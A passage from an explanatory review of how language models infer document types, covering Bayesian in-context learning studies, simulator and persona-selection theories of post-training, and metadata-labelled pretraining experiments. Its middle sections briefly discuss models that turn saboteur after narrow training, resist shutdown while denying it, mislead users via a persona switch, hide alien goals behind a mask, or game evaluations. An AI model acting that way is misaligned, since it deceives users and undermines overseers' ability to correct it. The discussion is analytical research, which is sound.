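| 4 | 84% | 92% | 100% |

They then gave GPT-3.5 sequences of heads and tails that repeated a pattern, and asked whether the process that produced them was random. The model gave a high probability that short sequences were random, but switched rapidly to the opposite answer as the sequences grew longer. When asked to generate flips, one version changed just as sharply from random-looking output to repeating the pattern. They took these sharp changes as evidence of selection.

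But averaging can produce sharp changes too. For a probability to rise from 10% to 90%, its odds must grow 81-fold, which takes between six and seven flips if each flip doubles the odds. On a graph that covers a hundred flips, the rise looks like a jump.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) later found S-shaped curves that fit the odds form without any selection step. The prompts contained up to 128 yes-or-no answers from a character with, for example, psychopathic traits, and the researchers measured how likely Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was to answer the next question in character. An equation with only two hypotheses, the character and everything else, predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. The equation has four adjustable parameters, and many S-shaped curves look alike, so the fit supports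 the odds form but doesn't rule out other explanations.

The study also found that evidence accumulates more slowly than the simple arithmetic implies, with N examples counting as only N^(1−α) examples for some α above zero. If the tokens of the news report behaved this way with α = 0.2, the odds would be even after about 50 tokens instead of 23. The study used tuned models, and a base model's α could differ.

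The training loss gives another reason to expect something closer to averaging. After two flips, the selecting predictor in the table gives zero probability to a break in the pattern, so a single break would make its loss infinite. Generated text may still look as if the model had selected a type. Each sampled token shifts the odds of each possible author, so an article can end up consistent with one author even if every prediction was an average.

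### Do real models follow Bayes' rule?

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests for the martingale property, which any Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data carries no information. For example, after seeing 50 flips of a biased coin, the predictor should give the same probability of heads for flip 51 as for flip 100. If it generates the flips in between itself, its prediction for flip 100 must stay the same on average, because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin.

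Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. On coin flips, most models passed when they generated only 25 further flips, but violations were more frequent after 100. On normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in words. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. On coin flips, the largest GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4, and the researchers suggest that instruction tuning may be responsible. If so, base models could be closer to the Bayesian ideal than the assistants built from them.

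However, the test assumes that order is irrelevant, and order matters in most documents. For example, people who make up coin flips avoid long runs, and the 2023 study by Bigelow and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 does too. A perfect predictor of web pages would predict this pattern in a list of flips, so it could fail the test while following Bayes' rule exactly. Models that fail the test are still unreliable for simulating truly random data.

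Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction and ask how much these effects increase a model's loss. After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was about 0.014 nats per flip higher than an ideal Bayesian predictor's, and the 14B model's was 0.008 higher. The researchers mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the predictions to prevent very low probabilities. The 7B model did worse on pairs of numbers related by a noisy straight line, where its excess loss was 0.09 nats after 100 pairs.

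A small excess alone doesn't make a predictor Bayesian, so Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a simpler rule, which gives each outcome a probability equal to its frequency so far. The models were closer to the Bayesian predictor, especially with little data, when the simpler rule gives zero probability to any outcome that hasn't yet occurred. With more data, the two rules' predictions converge, so the comparison becomes less informative.

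In tests ranging from philosophical examples to quantitative problems, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026, *From Prompts to Posteriors*) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. This is strong evidence against treating a model as a general-purpose Bayesian reasoner. It bears less directly on how models infer document types, because pretraining gives them much more practice at predicting how a recipe continues than at solving probability problems.

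### Inference or association

Output probabilities alone can't show whether a model infers a document's type or has only learned which words tend to go together. The mixture formula holds even if d records something pointless, such as whether the hundredth letter of a document is an "e", so agreement with the formula doesn't show that a model represents types. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove a related equivalence in *Context-Adaptive Inference*. For simple predictors with fixed features, linear outputs and squared loss, adapting the parameters to the context before predicting gives the same results as a single regression on combined features of the context and the input.

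Calling next-word prediction "inference" is a stronger claim if it describes what happens inside the model, where many cues feed into a few internal variables and those variables influence many predictions. Such a model should differ from a table of word associations in two ways. Changing one of the variables should change all the predictions that depend on it, as it did in the encyclopedia and Amazon review examples. A cue should also affect words that never accompanied it in training, provided that both are typical of the same kind of document.

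Other explanations of in-context learning don't require document types. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviews several, including induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. They could make a model continue a forum thread in the thread's own words without representing anything about forums. A model may also use induction heads for Bayesian prediction. In one experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe, small transformers developed induction heads whose predictions approached the Bayesian optimum. To show that a model has inferred a document type, an experiment therefore has to rule out copying, for instance by measuring the probabilities of words that don't appear in the prompt.

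## Theory: what post-training can change in those inferences

Post-training can change the mixture formula's predictions in three ways. It can reweight the types, changing p(d | text) so that the model infers a different type from the same text. It can change p(next | text, d) for some type, as when a model learns the syntax an assistant uses to call a calculator. It can also add a new type and tie it to the chat template. Because the template's special tokens are rare elsewhere, the new type can have a probability near 1 inside the template and near 0 outside it, leaving the model's other predictions unchanged.

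The bare question about Australia's capital was equally likely to come from a quiz, a forum thread, a textbook or a chat transcript. Suppose only the transcripts continue with "Canberra", and do so 80% of the time.

| Change | Weight of the type that answers | "Canberra", given that type | "Canberra" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Reweighting | 97% | 80% | 78% |
| Changed continuation | 25% | 99% | 25% |
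| New type, inside the template | 99% | 99% | 98% |

A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so reweighting alone could never raise the probability of "Canberra" above 80%. If a tuned model gives a reply more probability than its base model would in any type of document, training has done more than reweight. This test works only if the types are fixed beforehand. If a type could be as narrow as "transcripts in which the assistant says Canberra", every change would count as reweighting. A practical rule is to count only the types that some prompt can evoke in the base model.

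Removing the template helps tell the other two changes apart. A changed continuation should also appear in a transcript typed in plain text, but a new document type keyed to the special tokens should disappear without them.

### What reward training aims at

For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best possible result has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

As before, x is a request, y a complete reply, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. π₀(y|x) is the model's probability of giving the reply before this training, and π*(y|x) is its ideal probability afterwards. Z(x) is the sum of π₀ · exp(r/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The usual short form, π* ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β), omits Z(x).

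The objective for any candidate model π can be written as β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood.

Suppose a base model gives one reply a probability of one in a million, and this reply gets a reward 1 higher than all the others, which get equal rewards. Its odds then grow by a factor of exp(1/β).

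| β | Odds multiply by | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

The base model's probability for the reply therefore determines the penalty for making it more likely, and enough reward can outweigh that penalty. Making the reply certain means moving ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats from the starting point. At β = 0.1 the penalty for that move is 1.38, which is more than the extra reward, but at β = 0.05 it is only 0.69.

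If the base model gives a reply a probability of exactly zero, no reward can raise it. In practice, sampling is the more important limit. A run that draws 10,000 replies to this request has about a 1% chance of including the rare one, and the model can't learn from a reward it never receives. Training may still reach that reply in steps, if partly correct replies earn some reward and make the full solution more likely. When developers drop the penalty, the formula no longer applies, and the base model matters only as the starting point for training and the source of its first samples.

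Even in this ideal form, reward training is rarely pure reweighting. For example, a question might have a 10% chance of reaching a careful expert, who is right 80% of the time, and a 90% chance of reaching a casual poster, who is right 10% of the time. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Base model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the expert is speaking | 10% | 29% | 47% |
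| Expert is right | 80% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Casual poster is right | 10% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| Right answers overall | 17% | 60% | over 99.9% |

The expert's share levels off at 47% because that is the probability that a speaker who gives a right answer is an expert (0.08 out of 0.17). More than half of the ideal model's replies come from a casual poster who is almost never wrong, a character that the corpus doesn't contain. The optimum would amount to reweighting the types only if all replies of a given type earned the same reward.

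But the formula treats each request separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all requests, so training on one changes the replies to others, including many that never appeared in training. The accounts that follow differ mainly over what spreads from one request to another.

### Simulators

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling models trained on prediction "simulators", and the characters and processes in their text "simulacra". janus compared a simulator to the laws of physics, which govern a student sitting an exam but are not what the exam tests. Likewise, a wrong answer from GPT-3 may reflect the ignorance of the character that the prompt set up, and another prompt might produce a character who answers correctly.

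A simulator can produce competent or incompetent characters with any goal without having that goal itself. Janus also saw no reason for a simulator to favor text that is easier to predict. During pretraining, its predictions never affect its later inputs, so training doesn't reward it for steering toward predictable text.

Janus wrote about base models and left open how far reinforcement learning from human feedback would move them from simulation. In *Janus' Simulators* (2023), Scott Alexander thought that ChatGPT could still only simulate, though he had earlier believed it had become something like an oracle. He thought that punishing it for bad characters had left it with a single good one, the helpful, harmless and honest Assistant, which is the extreme case of reweighting. On this view, ChatGPT is playing a character when it calls itself a machine learning model, just as it would be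 if it spoke as Darth Vader, but the Assistant's claim happens to be true.

### A character with gaps

Reweighting can select the Assistant only if pretraining supplied one. *the void* (2025), an essay by nostalgebraist, treats the Assistant as a character that developers created from scratch and described only thinly. In discussing the essay, nostalgebraist traces most of the character's noticeable traits to choices that developers made early on, perhaps without much thought, and to the model's attempts to fill in what they left out. The model fills these gaps partly with what people write about language models. Having the character describe itself as a next-token predictor makes the problem worse, because that description does little to indicate what such a character would say.

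In the mixture formula, this Assistant is a new type, and the model bases its continuations on those of related types. Its behaviour should be least predictable where its description gives the least detail. Nostalgebraist expects a more fully described character to refuse requests more predictably, because the refusals would follow from who the character is.

One reader of *the void* suggested training a model to reply as Abraham Lincoln would, with his own writings as the standard. Because those writings come from one coherent person, if an invented assistant shows problems that the Lincoln model doesn't, gaps or contradictions in the assistant's description are a likely cause. The same reader noted that assistants deny that they would resist being shut down, although models have shown such resistance. Training may therefore instil something different from the character developers intended.

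In *Jan's Shortform*, Jan admires the essay but thinks it underestimates post-training. Jan writes that it would be convenient if post-training only strengthened some of the base model's circuits and weakened others, because simulator theory would then still apply. Jan thinks the theory works well for base models but is hard to use for describing what happens to them afterwards. The casual poster who is almost never wrong is a small example, since reweighting the original speakers could not produce him.

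### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues put the idea in terms of probability. Pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, the characters it can simulate, which include real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Each post-training example, a request x with a reply y, is evidence about which of them the Assistant is. In symbols,

p(persona | examples) ∝ p(persona) × p(y₁ | x₁, persona) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, persona).

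To predict what an AI system will do, one then asks what the resulting Assistant would do.

Suppose that an honest Assistant starts out 1,000 times as probable as a saboteur, and that the saboteur is twice as likely to give each reply in a narrow training set. Ten examples make the two about equally probable, and twenty make the saboteur about 1,000 times as probable. The model would then behave like a saboteur even on subjects the examples didn't cover. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment, the spread of bad conduct from narrow training, in this way. If each request had asked for sabotage, an honest Assistant that follows instructions would have given the same replies, and the odds would have barely changed. The arithmetic is only a guide, because the learning rate and the number of passes through the data also affect how much each example counts.

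On this account, post-training can still teach new skills. For example, no persona in the pretraining data knew Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, so the model learns that the Assistant knows it. The Assistant also doesn't have to be one consistent character. Training leaves a distribution over possible characters, which the conversation narrows further. A prompt full of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests is therefore strong evidence that the Assistant in this conversation complies with everything.

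A model may also drop the character and continue text as a base model would. It may also play the character badly, much as an author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too.

With so many allowances, the account is hard to refute, and its supporters can easily explain results after the fact. If the saboteur's examples had changed nothing else, a supporter could have said that most people who write such replies are merely careless. The account is about changes in probability, which partly answers this objection. If malicious authors are rare but ten times as likely as others to write such replies, their probability should rise from, say, 0.1% to about 1%. But the factor of ten is a guess unless somebody estimates it before the experiment.

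The most falsifiable claim, from Marks and colleagues, is that the refinements happen "roughly within the space of existing personas". An assistant whose mix of traits matched no plausible character would be evidence against it.

### How much the persona explains

Marks and colleagues set out a range of answers to whether the system could still surprise developers who understood everything about the Assistant's beliefs, values and goals.

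On the operating-system view, the model is a neutral engine that runs the Assistant, and any goals belong to the characters. In the strictest version, fine-tuning only conditions a predictor on new evidence, which Marks and colleagues think is too strong a claim. The masked shoggoth view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is the opposite extreme. In this view, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them.

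The router view lies between these. It holds that post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to play. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice on most subjects and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened, so no character is lying, but the system still misleads its users. The switch only reweights existing personas, so a persona-level explanation can fail to account for the system's behaviour even when training has added no new type.

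*Are We Aligning the Model or Just Its Mask* considers what the operating-system and shoggoth views imply for developers. Giving the Assistant good values may be most of what aligning the model requires if the operating-system view is right, but under the shoggoth view the same training may improve only the Assistant persona and not the model behind it.

Marks and colleagues expect the persona to explain a lot of a post-trained model's behavior, because adjusting a persona is probably easier for the network than developing a separate source of goals. Post-training for assistants consists almost entirely of conversations, and it rewards replies that a helpful, knowledgeable person might give. A network that can already simulate such people can fit this data by adjusting one of them.

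By the same argument, the account will probably fit future systems less well. More reinforcement learning gives a network more opportunity to develop something new. Future systems may also work in settings that no human character has faced, such as reading industrial sensors or running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. And if personas stay close to the people and machines in the corpus, they are a poor model for a system far more capable than any of those people or machines. But newer corpora contain a lot about earlier AI assistants, so an unusual assistant may become a familiar character. Marks and colleagues saw no sign that the account became less predictive of behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

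In a later, less encouraging essay, *LLM assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent* (2026), nostalgebraist reports the impression that recent models' writing changes direction abruptly more often than older models' did, and that their personalities have a similar quality. This is compatible with the persona selection model, which doesn't require a coherent Assistant. Incoherence could come from a wide distribution of personas, and *Are We Aligning the Model or Just Its Mask* suggests one way such a distribution could arise. Human raters judge single replies and disagree with one another, so they reward traits that don't belong to any one character. But asking "what would the Assistant do?" is less useful when the distribution is very wide.

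### From predictor to actor

A rival account holds that training on outcomes turns a predictor into an actor, whose probabilities are choices about what to do. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token of text that someone else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for the outcome of a whole reply that it wrote itself. Reinforcement learning can therefore favor a token for what it makes possible later, even if no author would have been likely to write it.

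The formula for π* shows how a model's answer probabilities can stop matching its evidence. Suppose the evidence makes answer A 60% likely to be right and answer B 40%. A predictor of correct answers does best to give those same probabilities. An actor that gets a reward of 1 for a right answer can expect 0.6 from A and 0.4 from B. If it starts from the predictor's probabilities, then at β = 0.05 the odds of choosing A grow by a factor of exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, and the probability of choosing A rises to 98.8%. Entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.07 nats, although the model has learned nothing more about which answer is right.

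Training on outcomes can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues cite networks that started from random parameters and reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go without human games. Assistants, however, start from a pretrained model, and an actor could grow out of a persona. Marks and colleagues compare post-training to the way evolution adapted one ancestral forelimb to many uses. A bat's wing also developed from that forelimb and is very different from a leg, so an actor that grew out of a persona could likewise end up very different from it.

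### What each account predicts

| Account | Replies inside the chat template | Text outside the template | Traits that nobody trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, extended to tuned models | A good enough prompt gets the same replies from the base model | Matches the base model | Resemble those of similar characters in the corpus |
| *the void* | Vary most where developers specified least | Mostly matches the base model | Follow what people write about AI |
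| Persona selection model | May include new skills, used in character | Mostly matches the base model, with some of the Assistant's traits | Fit the kind of person who would give the trained replies |
| Actor | Have low entropy and lead towards rewarded outcomes | May also change, if the habit isn't tied to the template | Help to earn reward, even in combinations that no character has |

The entries describe tendencies, and some go a little beyond what the accounts' supporters have written. The persona selection model and the actor account differ most clearly over how much the reason for a reply matters. Two models could be trained on identical replies, with requests that ask for bad behaviour in only one of the training sets. The models should behave very differently on other subjects if training works as evidence about character, and less differently if it only strengthens whatever earned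 reward.

An agent also benefits from telling its own words apart from other people's, because it controls only its own. A model trained only on other people's text has little reason to learn the difference.

Some behaviour doesn't help us tell which account is right. A system that seeks power or games an evaluation may be playing an ambitious character, or it may be pursuing a goal that belongs to no character, and its words could be the same in both cases.

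## Pretraining experiments that label or select documents by source

Most pretraining documents don't include their source, so a model has to infer it from the text. In metadata conditioning, researchers remove this step by putting a label, such as a web address, before each document. If inferring the source is an important part of learning to predict text, a model trained with these labels should learn something different from one trained on the same documents without them.

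*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates source labeling with a corpus drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, a few Reddit-like sentences can shift the model's predictions toward Reddit text. A label identifies the source, so the model only has to predict how text from that source continues.

Labeling training documents by source goes back to CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues released in 2019. CTRL's training documents began with control codes, such as the name of the site they came from, and a user could start a prompt with the same code to get that kind of text. Other researchers later used special tokens similarly to mark unsafe text. Researchers have more recently tested whether labels also help a model learn, even if later prompts don't include them.

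### How much a label can save

For a perfect predictor, a label can reduce the expected loss over a whole document by at most the label's entropy. If two sources are equally common, that limit is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is less than 0.001 nats per token in a 1,000-token document. Even for a label with 576 equally common values, the limit is 6.4 nats, or about 0.006 nats per token.

Labels might still help a real model, which is far from perfect while it is learning. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of web pages about Apple's Tim Cook, which include both biographies and a meme that says "Tim doesn't cook anymore". A label could help a model tell the jokes from the facts before it has learned to recognise memes.

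### Web addresses, topics and random strings

In a method they called MeCo, Gao and colleagues put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left out the domain names for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. In their main experiment, they trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and averaged the models' scores on ten benchmarks. Each benchmark prompt included five solved examples and no domain name.

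| Label during training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| Only the ending of the domain, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| A topic of two or three words, written by another model | 56.6 |

Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so training with labels took a third less data. Perplexity, e raised to the average loss, was no better with labels (13.3) than without (13.2).

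The random strings worked as well as real domain names, which suggests that the labels help by showing which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or may organise what it learns better, but they did not test which explanation is right.

The results in the table are too noisy to rank the better labels. Each benchmark contributed at most 1,000 questions, so chance alone could move an average by about half a point, and each model was trained only once. The overall gain is more credible because it also appeared with two other web corpora and with models of 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

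Adding a label to the prompt also changed the model's answers. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, the MeCo model scored 54.7% without a label or solved examples. It scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model's parameters were the same each time, so the score without a label understated what it could do.

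### Why the studies disagree

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested several kinds of label on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and labelled 90% of the text throughout training. The model whose labels were full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. After 100 billion, it averaged 47.8% on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training.

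The other two labels, a whole-number quality score and one of 576 combinations of topic and format, did not help. Adding the quality score to the address lowered the average to 46.1%. Topic and format labels were still useful for steering the model's output.

This appears to contradict MeCo, in which topics worked about as well as addresses. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found a likely reason. MeCo's topics were free descriptions with no fixed list, whereas *URLs Help, Topics Guide* had used preset categories. In the same setup as before, finer labels did help:

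| Label | Coarse version | Average (%) | Fine version | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 3, 4 or 5 | 46.6 | 25 to 50 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format | 576 combinations | 46.7 | Free descriptions | 47.3 |

The model trained with fine quality scores matched 100 billion tokens of ordinary training after 60 billion, and the one trained with free descriptions did so after 80 billion. *Beyond URLs* concludes that labels need to be fine-grained. But the number of categories can't be all that matters, because the fine quality score has only 26 values, while the topic and format label, which didn't help, has 576. The gains of 0.6 points are also uncertain. They are averages over three runs, but the ordinary model's scores probably come from only one, because they are identical to those in the earlier study.

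*URLs Help, Topics Guide* also tried MeCo's training schedule but, unlike MeCo, found no improvement over ordinary training, possibly because the data, model and evaluation software were different. Its dataset, FineWeb-Edu, may also be less varied than MeCo's DCLM, in which case a label would add less information.

Full addresses were the only labels that clearly lowered the training loss. An address such as en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata contains words that will soon appear in the document, which the model can copy. But copying can't explain the whole benefit of labels. In *Beyond URLs*, the domain name alone gave an average score of 47.2%, compared with 46.9% for the part after it, which contains most of the words worth copying. MeCo's random strings also helped, although they contained no words to copy.

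Fan, Hashemi and colleagues also put the label after the document, which trains the model to infer the label. When the labels were free-form descriptions of topic and format, the result was again 47.3%. This suggests that practice at identifying a document's type can help with other tasks, although a web address placed there helped very little.

### An experiment with artificial grammars

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial document types because nobody knows the full set of types on the real web. Each document starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with two or three new symbols, further rules replace each of those, and five rounds produce a string of 32 to 243 symbols. Each round has two possible sets of rules, which gives 2⁵ = 32 grammars. The grammar is the hidden document type, and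 a label can reveal which set of rules was used in some or all of the rounds.

The researchers trained small transformers with labels for zero, one, three or five rounds. They hid the labels of half the training documents, so every model had some training without them. They then gave each model the start of an unlabeled string and checked whether the completed string was valid under any of the grammars.

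| Rounds labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Labels for three rounds were disastrous with five-token prompts and mildly helpful with longer ones. Labels for all five rounds never helped clearly.

Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the grammar from the models' internal states, to test whether the models had identified it. After five tokens, the classifiers did about as well as chance on models trained with three or five labels, but better on the model trained without labels. After 50 to 100 tokens, the difference had mostly disappeared.

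The paper explains this result using the two factors in the mixture formula. Labelled documents teach the model the first factor, how each grammar continues, but give it no practice at the second, inferring the grammar from the text. The model therefore benefits from this training when a long prompt makes the grammar obvious, but does worse when a short prompt leaves the grammar uncertain.

The fall to 0% probably exaggerates the damage. Without labels, the models' average losses differed by less than 0.001 nats at every position the researchers checked. Models this similar would hardly differ so much in their results if the software sampled tokens at random from their predicted probabilities. The software may instead have always chosen the most probable token, so tiny differences in probability could decide the outcome. This fits the results for one-token prompts, where accuracy with one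 label was 20% with a standard deviation of 40 points. A standard deviation that large is possible only if every run scored either 0% or 100%.

Results on real text fit the explanation loosely. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, web addresses raised the average by 1.1 points when the prompt contained five solved examples, but by only 0.2 points without examples. The labels didn't lower the average even without examples, perhaps because a single benchmark question is usually longer than five tokens. *Beyond URLs* found that labels made a document's topic, quality and author easier to read from a model's internal states. This seems to contradict Higuchi and colleagues, but *Beyond URLs* took those states from as late as the 100th token, by which point the artificial grammars were also easy to identify.

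### Training on one register at a time

Selecting documents is a blunter method than labelling them. Myntti and colleagues trained separate models on each of the nine main web registers, and others on narrower categories and mixtures. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The researchers tested the models on nine benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt.

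| Training register | Relatively strong on | Relatively weak on |
|---|---|---|
| How-to-Instructions | Physical common sense, completing a passage | Academic subjects, everyday knowledge |
| Informational Description | Academic subjects, science exams | Middling or low on most others |
| Opinion | Pronoun puzzles, social situations, everyday knowledge | No consistent weakness |
| Narrative | Social situations, pronoun puzzles | Hard science questions |
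| Lyrical, Machine Translation, Informational Persuasion | None | All nine |

The model trained only on news had one of the worst averages, although people usually think of news as good text. The model trained only on opinion ranked fourth among the nine single-register models. A model trained on the whole corpus beat all nine, but lost to one trained on hybrids of instructions and information.

The best mixtures combined those hybrids with instructions, descriptions and opinion, and did better than FineWeb, a carefully filtered web corpus. Adding forums and spoken text lowered the scores. These registers may be harmful, or they may only have taken space from more useful ones, since every model had the same token budget.

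A benchmark question is also a document, which complicates the comparison. A model trained on instructions may do well on questions about physical tasks because it learned more about objects, or because the questions resemble its training text. Myntti and colleagues point out that the model trained on song lyrics scored poorly partly because none of the tests measures poetic ability. That model also had only 20 billion distinct tokens to learn from.

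Even within one language, training on a register doesn't always improve scores on related material. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) continued the pretraining of nine models on 30 million tokens of either formal or informal Québec French. Training on the informal text lowered eight models' scores on a test of Québec expressions but raised all nine models' scores on standard French expressions. Grammar scores hardly changed.

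### From small models to large ones

These experiments are small by current standards. Most of them used 100 billion training tokens, while Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 59 times as many. MeCo's largest model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 80 billion tokens. A saving of 40% early in training doesn't show that labels would improve a model after trillions of tokens. A large model might recognise sources so quickly that labels add little, or it might make better use of the labels. MeCo's gains were somewhat greater above a billion parameters, but the trend was noisy.

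Some benchmarks were also too hard for these models to give informative results. The models in the two studies from Fan's group scored about 32% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%. Multiple-choice scores also depend on both what a model knows and how well it recognises the format, so they aren't direct evidence of whether labels improved the model's inference about documents. Gao and colleagues did not study how labels interact with post-training.

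Some developers have used labels at a much larger scale anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 11 billion active parameters whose training texts each began with labels for content type, language, domain and source. *JT-Safe* (2025) describes a model with 35 billion parameters that trained on 6.2 trillion tokens, with added information about each text's real-world context. Measuring how much the labels contributed would require comparing each model with an otherwise identical one trained without them.

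### Do models learn more from some sources?

A model might also learn more from a source it recognises as useful. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, mixed invented biographies with junk that made up seven-eighths of the training data. The junk greatly reduced how many facts the model stored. Adding one special token to the useful documents partly reversed this reduction, although nothing in training explained what the token meant.

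Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested reliability more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on statements that gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Other training examples contained questions and answers about the aliases, and the answers always agreed with the statements under one tag and contradicted those under the other.

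The researchers then trained the model on new statements with both tags but no questions. The model answered questions about the new aliases better if the statement had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. A much smaller model trained from scratch on number puzzles showed a weaker version of the effect, so it doesn't depend on ordinary pretraining. On a test that asked for a person's name directly, the model did better with statements that had carried an entirely new tag than with those that had carried the reliable one, which remains unexplained.

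Pretrained models also seem to treat writing style as a sign of reliability. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conflicting facts about 1,000 invented people. For instance, a text in newspaper style gave one birth date for a person, and a text in the style of a novel gave another. The fine-tuned model assigned the newspaper's version the higher probability 63.9% of the time. It also favoured newspapers over social media (60.7%) and correct spelling over misspelling (59.5%), but had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It still preferred newspapers over novels when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so it wasn't just matching styles.

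Li and colleagues reversed this preference by adding neutral texts that agreed with the novels nine times as often as with the newspapers, after which the model favoured the novels. When the neutral texts agreed with both equally often, the model had almost no preference. Li and colleagues suspect that models learn in pretraining which styles tend to agree with the rest of the corpus, but they tested this only in fine-tuning.

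A statement can agree with other texts and still be false. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on right and wrong solutions to the same mathematics problems. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would assign the right solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned it 59%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of every size assigned it between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the length of the answers. So the models didn't filter out the false rule, presumably because a consistent false rule is as easy to learn as a true one.

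A finished model may also trust a named source in its prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. The models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that such preferences could completely override the sources' content, and that simple instructions often failed to remove them.

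These preferences may not be good judgements of reliability. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models and found that the models were close to chance at giving more weight to reliable sources. A source's popularity influenced the models about twice as much as its reliability, though neither influenced them strongly. Newer and larger models did no better.

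### Labels that text can't overwrite

A label at the start of a document is still text, and later text can outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues therefore trained models with 400 million and 3 billion parameters that receive labels through a separate channel. A second network processes the labels and passes the result to the language model, but the text can't change anything in that channel. The larger model's labels come from 844 features of meaning that another model detected in the training text. They also spliced unrelated passages together so that the labels would be a better guide than the preceding text.

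The larger model followed its labels more strongly than comparable open models followed prompts or direct changes to their internal states. It also resisted prompts designed to steer it away from its labels. The smaller model beat an ordinary model with the same parameter count and training recipe, which makes it more likely that the separate channel caused the improvement. But when nobody sets the labels, the model predicts them from the text so far, so the text again influences what kind of document the model continues.

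## Prompting and probing experiments on base models

An ordinary base model has no separate channel for labels, so it has to infer from the prompt what kind of document it is continuing. Researchers can study this inference by changing the prompt and comparing the continuations, or by looking for signs of the document type in the model's internal states. The best-known prompting experiments on base models date from 2021, and much of the more recent work uses tuned models.

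### Prompts as document openings

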